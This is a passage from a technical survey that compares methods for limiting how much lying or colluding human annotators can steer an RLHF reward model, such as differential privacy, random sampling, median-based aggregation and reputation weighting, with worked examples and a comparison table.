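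Personal models can't satisfy preferences about what other people see. Members of a small religious community may want the assistant to describe their beliefs accurately to outsiders. Their personal models can give accurate descriptions, but only to members, who already know what they believe. To change the answers outsiders get, members have to influence the shared model. At ε = 0.1, they again need at least 40 people to raise the probability of an accurate description from 0.05 to 0.9.

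## Can each annotator's influence be limited more cheaply by other means?

A developer who only wants to discourage lying can ask for less than differential privacy, because what matters is the difference one annotator makes to the probabilities, not the ratio. The standard measure of this difference is the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set S of results:

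TV(P, Q) = max |P(S) − Q(S)|

Suppose an annotator's lie changes the distribution of results from P to Q, and her utility is between 0 and 1. The lie helps her most if she values every result that becomes more likely at 1 and all the others at 0. Her gain is then the total increase in the probability of those more likely results, which is at most the total variation distance TV(P, Q). So a procedure is η-strategyproof if no annotator can move the distribution of results by more than η in total variation.

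This condition is the same as (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = η. A δ of 0.05 would be far too large to protect secrets, but it limits the gain from lying to the same amount whether there are a hundred annotators or a million.

### Drawing annotators at random

The simplest way to use this freedom is a version of random dictatorship, in which the developer picks one annotator at random and trains the model only on her comparisons. An annotator who lies affects the result only if the developer picks her, so η = 1/n, but the finished model fully reveals one person's tastes.

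Choosing one annotator at random and using only their preferences is also inaccurate. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer formal responses, a majority vote satisfies 70 of them, while a random draw satisfies 58 on average. The developer also learns from only one person's comparisons, so with 10,000 annotators who share the same preferences, the error in the estimated reward weights is about 100 times as large as it would be with everyone's comparisons.

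Drawing s of the n annotators instead of one reduces both problems and limits the gain from lying to s/n. With 10,000 annotators and s = 500, the limit is 0.05, about the same as the limit under differential privacy at ε = 0.1.

For a single yes/no question, adding privacy noise is much more accurate than sampling at this level. The noise changes the estimated share of "yes" answers by about 0.14 percentage points, while the share in a sample of 500 is typically off by 2.2 points. But privacy noise grows with the number of reward weights, d. At d = 100, the error formula for AUP-RLHF, the annotator-level method described earlier, gives about twice the ordinary error if its logarithms are ignored and about 40 times if the largest of them is included. Training on 500 of the 10,000 annotators gives about 4.5 times the ordinary error for any d. Sampling may therefore lose less accuracy when the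 reward model is large and the number of annotators is moderate.

Annotators must not know whom the developer will draw. If the developer draws 500 people first and asks only them, each knows that her comparisons will count, and the limit on her gain no longer holds. So the developer has to pay for 9,500 sets of comparisons that it will never use.

### A median of everyone's reward weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses everyone's comparisons and adds no noise. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of reward weights that makes an annotator's comparisons most probable. The developer:

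1. fits a separate set of d reward weights to each annotator's comparisons;
2. surrounds each estimate with a range of weights that would also fit her comparisons reasonably well;
3. picks one set of weights from each annotator's range, takes the median for every feature, and collects the medians from all possible picks;
4. scores each policy by its utility under the least favourable of these medians;
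5. chooses the policy with the highest score.

Suppose five annotators have weights of −0.6, −0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 on formality, and the policy can set formality anywhere from −1 to 1. If the developer knows the weights exactly, the median is 0.3, so the policy sets formality to its maximum of 1. Nobody can gain by lying. The three annotators with positive weights already have what they want, and the other two are below the median, so claiming a stronger dislike wouldn't move it.

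Now suppose the developer knows each weight only to within 0.4. The median could be from −0.1 to 0.7, so both more and less formality might do harm, and the cautious policy stays at 0. The middle annotator, whose true weight is 0.3, can gain by judging as if it were 1. The possible medians then run from 0.1 to 0.9, the policy moves to 1, and her utility rises from 0 to 0.3. If the developer knew each weight to within 0.2, she would get the same result by judging honestly.

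More comparisons therefore reduce the incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an annotator's gain is at most of order

κ√(d/m)

Here κ measures how poorly an annotator's comparisons cover the possible policies. It is large if some policies depend on features that hardly varied between the responses she judged. She can't change κ by lying, because it depends only on which pairs of responses the developer gave her.

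With κ = 1, d = 100 and constants left out, a limit of 0.05 requires 40,000 comparisons from each annotator. Including the constants increases this number. One of them is about 5 if scores stay between −1 and 1, but about 150 if they range from −5 to 5, because it is hard to tell how strong a preference is when choices are nearly unanimous. A developer who uses differential privacy can reach the same limit with few comparisons per person by adding noise, but the noise reduces accuracy.

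### When the median's guarantees fail

The proof assumes that policies can set every feature independently, so that the possible average features fill a box, or hyperrectangle. Real features often conflict. For example, a response can't be both very detailed and very short.

A conflict of this kind makes lying profitable even if the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly. Suppose the policy has to choose between detailed and brief responses, and three annotators value them as follows:

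| Annotator | Detailed | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The medians are 0.5 for detail and 0.6 for brevity, so the policy chooses brief responses. If the first annotator claims to value detail at 1, the median for detail rises to 0.9 and the policy switches to detailed responses. Her utility rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and collecting more comparisons would not remove this gain.

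Coalitions can manipulate the median even when the features are independent. A majority vote on each question amounts to taking the median of three people's weights, so the two annotators who traded votes on emojis and tables were manipulating a median. Differential privacy would have limited their gain.

The algorithm can also reduce average utility when everyone is honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound this loss by a quantity of order

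√(d/n) + n√(d/m)

if the comparisons cover the best policy well. For 1,000 annotators and d = 10, keeping n√(d/m) at 0.1 would take a billion comparisons from each. This is probably too pessimistic. The factor n arises because the proof adds up everyone's estimation errors, but if each annotator's weight on a feature is accurate to within 0.1, so is the median, however many annotators there are.

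The √(d/n) part seems too optimistic. It relies on a lemma that the median approaches the mean as the number of annotators grows, which is false for skewed preferences. Suppose 950 annotators have a weight of 0.02 in favour of tables, and 50 screen-reader users have a weight of 1 against them. The median favours tables, so the policy always uses them and average utility is −0.031, whereas always using plain text would give +0.031. The loss of 0.062 stays the same with a million annotators in the same proportions.

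The median is designed to exclude how strongly a minority feels, because counting strength of feeling would reward exaggeration. Recruiting 40 people can be enough to protect a minority preference with a suitable differentially private procedure, but under the median the minority has to grow to half of the annotators.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their theorems to multi-step tasks, but their paper contains no experiments. It therefore doesn't show how large the gains and losses would be for a language model, whose features are unlikely to be independent.

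### Limiting the pull of each vote

The geometric median considers all features together and picks the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's ideal point. Each annotator pulls the result towards her ideal with the same force, however far away it is, so she can't pull harder by exaggerating. If fewer than half of the annotators lie, they can't move the result arbitrarily far.

An annotator can still gain by misreporting the direction of her pull. Suppose the other annotators resist changes in length four times as strongly as changes in formality, and one annotator's full force moves the result by 0.01 on formality or 0.0025 on length. If her ideal is equally far from the result on both, an honest report moves the result about 0.0063 towards it. She can increase this to 0.0073 by reporting an ideal that is further away on formality. The lie gains her only 0.001 because her force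 is small compared with everyone else's.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) studied such lies in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*. They prove that the factor by which a liar can bring the result closer to her ideal can be arbitrarily large. The factor is bounded, however, in very large groups whose ideals are independent draws from the same distribution. Lying helps the liar more if people disagree most about the dimensions they care about most.

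Lê-Nguyên Hoang, one of the paper's authors, also helped to create Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos to produce public recommendations. Most volunteers judge only a few of the videos, so one person could easily decide the score of a video that few others have seen. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024), which Hoang co-wrote, describes scores with a fixed cap on each voter's effect. One of its components is a median with an added penalty for moving away from zero. If xᵢ is the score that voter i gives, the combined score is the z that minimises

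z²/(2L) + Σ |z − xᵢ|

where L sets the cap. With L = 0.1, three voters who all give a video a 1 raise its score only to 0.3, and it takes ten to reach 1. If one voter changes her report, the score moves by at most 0.2. The price is that videos with few voters stay near zero even if everyone who watched them agrees, which is a disadvantage for specialist subjects.

A cap on scores doesn't limit the gain from lying unless the developer also randomises the choice of response. If the developer used the capped scores as the quality function in the exponential mechanism, with sensitivity Δ = 0.2, the choice would be differentially private.

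### Earning influence through accuracy

A system can give more influence to people who have been right before, instead of giving everyone the same amount. *The Influence Limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes a system that predicts whether a particular user will like an item and later learns what that user thought of it. Each rater has a reputation that starts at a small number, such as 0.001. When a rater rates an item, the system moves its prediction towards the one her rating implies, by a fraction equal to her reputation, capped at 1. Her reputation later falls if her rating pointed in the wrong direction. If it pointed in the right direction, her reputation rises in proportion to her influence and to how much her rating would have reduced the squared error.

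When a rater adds error, she loses at least that much reputation, and her reputation can't fall below zero. Her total harm can therefore exceed her total help by no more than her starting reputation. A company with 1,000 fake accounts that each start with a reputation of 0.001 can add at most 1 in total to the squared error, about as much as one completely wrong prediction.

This protection also discards much of what honest newcomers know until they reach full influence. If a rater's opinion would reduce the error by 0.1 each time, her reputation grows by 10% per item, and she needs 73 items to reach full influence. In *The Information Cost of Manipulation-Resistance in Recommender Systems* (2008), Resnick and Sami prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Any system that limits the harm from k fake accounts to c must discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows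 at least in proportion to ln(k/c).

Honesty is the best strategy for raters who want as much influence as possible. But a rater who wants a particular result can build a reputation with many honest ratings and then use it to get that result with one dishonest rating. The system's predictions may still be better overall than they would be without her ratings.

### Weights for annotators of language models

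Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, apply a similar idea to language models. Their annotators judge pairs of responses that make opposite claims about a fact, such as whether a road is congested. Each annotator reports a probability that one response is right, and the developer averages the reports using weights. Road sensors later reveal the answer, and the developer multiplies each annotator's weight by

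1 − α · (her average squared error)

where α is a small number. An annotator who believes a road is congested with probability 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. Honesty therefore maximises her expected weight. Hao and Duan prove this for every annotator, whatever the others report.

Small changes to the formula remove this property. A common alternative multiplies the weight by e to the power of minus the squared error. The same annotator would then do best by reporting just over 80%, because the rule rewards gambling on being exactly right. Annotators can also manipulate methods that infer the right answer from their reports, since copying the majority can increase their weight.

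The theorem covers annotators who want weight, for example because it determines their pay, but not those who want to change the model. With 50 annotators and 10,000 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.019. If each round has 20 questions, an annotator can give a completely wrong answer to the one she cares about and lose less than 0.1% of her weight.

The method can also concentrate influence. In a simulation with five annotators, the most accurate one had more than 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. That concentration is useful for predicting traffic, where one person may know more than the others. But for questions of taste, no sensor can measure the right answer, and one annotator would effectively decide for everyone.

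Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, has to weight raters without knowing the right answers. Volunteers write notes about misleading posts, and others rate how helpful the notes are. The algorithm models each rating using the rater's general generosity, the note's quality, and how well the rater's ideology matches the note's. It removes the effects of generosity and ideology, then gives all raters equal weight when estimating quality.

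*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) weights each rater according to how closely her adjusted ratings have followed the estimated quality of notes. Suppose two raters with weights of 1.2 each give a note an adjusted rating of 0.4, and a third with a weight of 0.48 gives it −0.8. The note's estimated quality is about 0.19 with these weights, whereas it would be 0 with equal weights.

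Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. It needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, although they measured accuracy against each method's own later estimates. They also simulated 100 groups of raters who gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. The new weights reduced the damage to these notes' scores by 8% for groups of ten and 39% for groups of 40. The protection was probably weakest against the smallest groups because each member gave only ten false ratings and had at least 50 genuine ones.

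This is evidence of resistance to particular attacks, but Goyal and colleagues say that it isn't a full guarantee of strategyproofness and that reputations give people a new reason to manipulate. They found little connection between a rater's weight and how ideologically extreme she was. But the main model has only one dimension of ideology, so it could count other differences in taste as poor judgement. For example, a screen-reader user who consistently disagrees with other raters about formatting might lose influence.

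*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for differences in how annotators use a rating scale. Some people rarely rate a response below 60 out of 100, while others use the whole range. The method predicts each annotator's ratings from the reward model's scores, using a slope and intercept fitted to that annotator. If an annotator has given few ratings, the method pulls both numbers towards their averages across all annotators.

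Among 1,394 annotators, the correction reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3. It left the reward model unchanged, so the model picked the preferred response in 68.3% of pairs both before and after. An annotator who lied during the reward model's training would therefore keep all the influence she gained. Raj's guarantees concern prediction error, so they don't protect against lying.

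The table compares these methods with annotator-level differential privacy. T is the number of rounds.

| Method | Limit on one liar's gain | Coalitions of k | Accuracy | Minorities | Proofs and tests on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator-level privacy | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) | Same formula with kε | Noise grows with d | Limited by group size; clipping can hurt them further | Incentive proof; real-data tests of accuracy |
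| Training on s random annotators | s/n | ks/n | Discards the other n − s annotators' work | Proportional chance if s = 1; easily outvoted if s is large | Incentive proof; real-data tests of welfare for s = 1 |
| Pessimistic median | Order κ√(d/m) if features are independent | Can trade votes | Can lose welfare permanently if preferences are skewed | Majority decides each feature | Incentive proof; no experiments |
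| Geometric median | No fixed factor in general; one exists for large random groups | Limited pull if under half | Ignores strength of feeling | Distant ideals pull no harder | Partial incentive proof |
| Capped scores | None without a randomised choice | k times the cap | Scores with few voters stay near zero | Specialist subjects lose | Proof of the cap; Tournesol uses such methods |
| Influence limiter | Limits total error, not gain | k times the starting reputation | Discards information from newcomers | Depends on whose opinions the system predicts | Incentive proof for raters who want influence |
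| Weighting by verified accuracy | Zero if she wants weight; none if she wants to steer the model | Can't raise each other's weights | Extra error per round shrinks like √(ln n / T) | Unusual views lose weight if they predict badly | Incentive proof for weight; fine-tuning test on real radio data |
| Quality-weighted Community Notes | None | 8% to 39% less damage in simulated attacks | 26% to 40% fewer ratings needed | Tastes outside the ideology scale may lose weight | No incentive proof; 45 million real ratings |
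| Per-annotator calibration | None | None | 8.6% lower prediction error | Personal scales, but the same shared ranking | No incentive proof; ratings from 1,394 real annotators |
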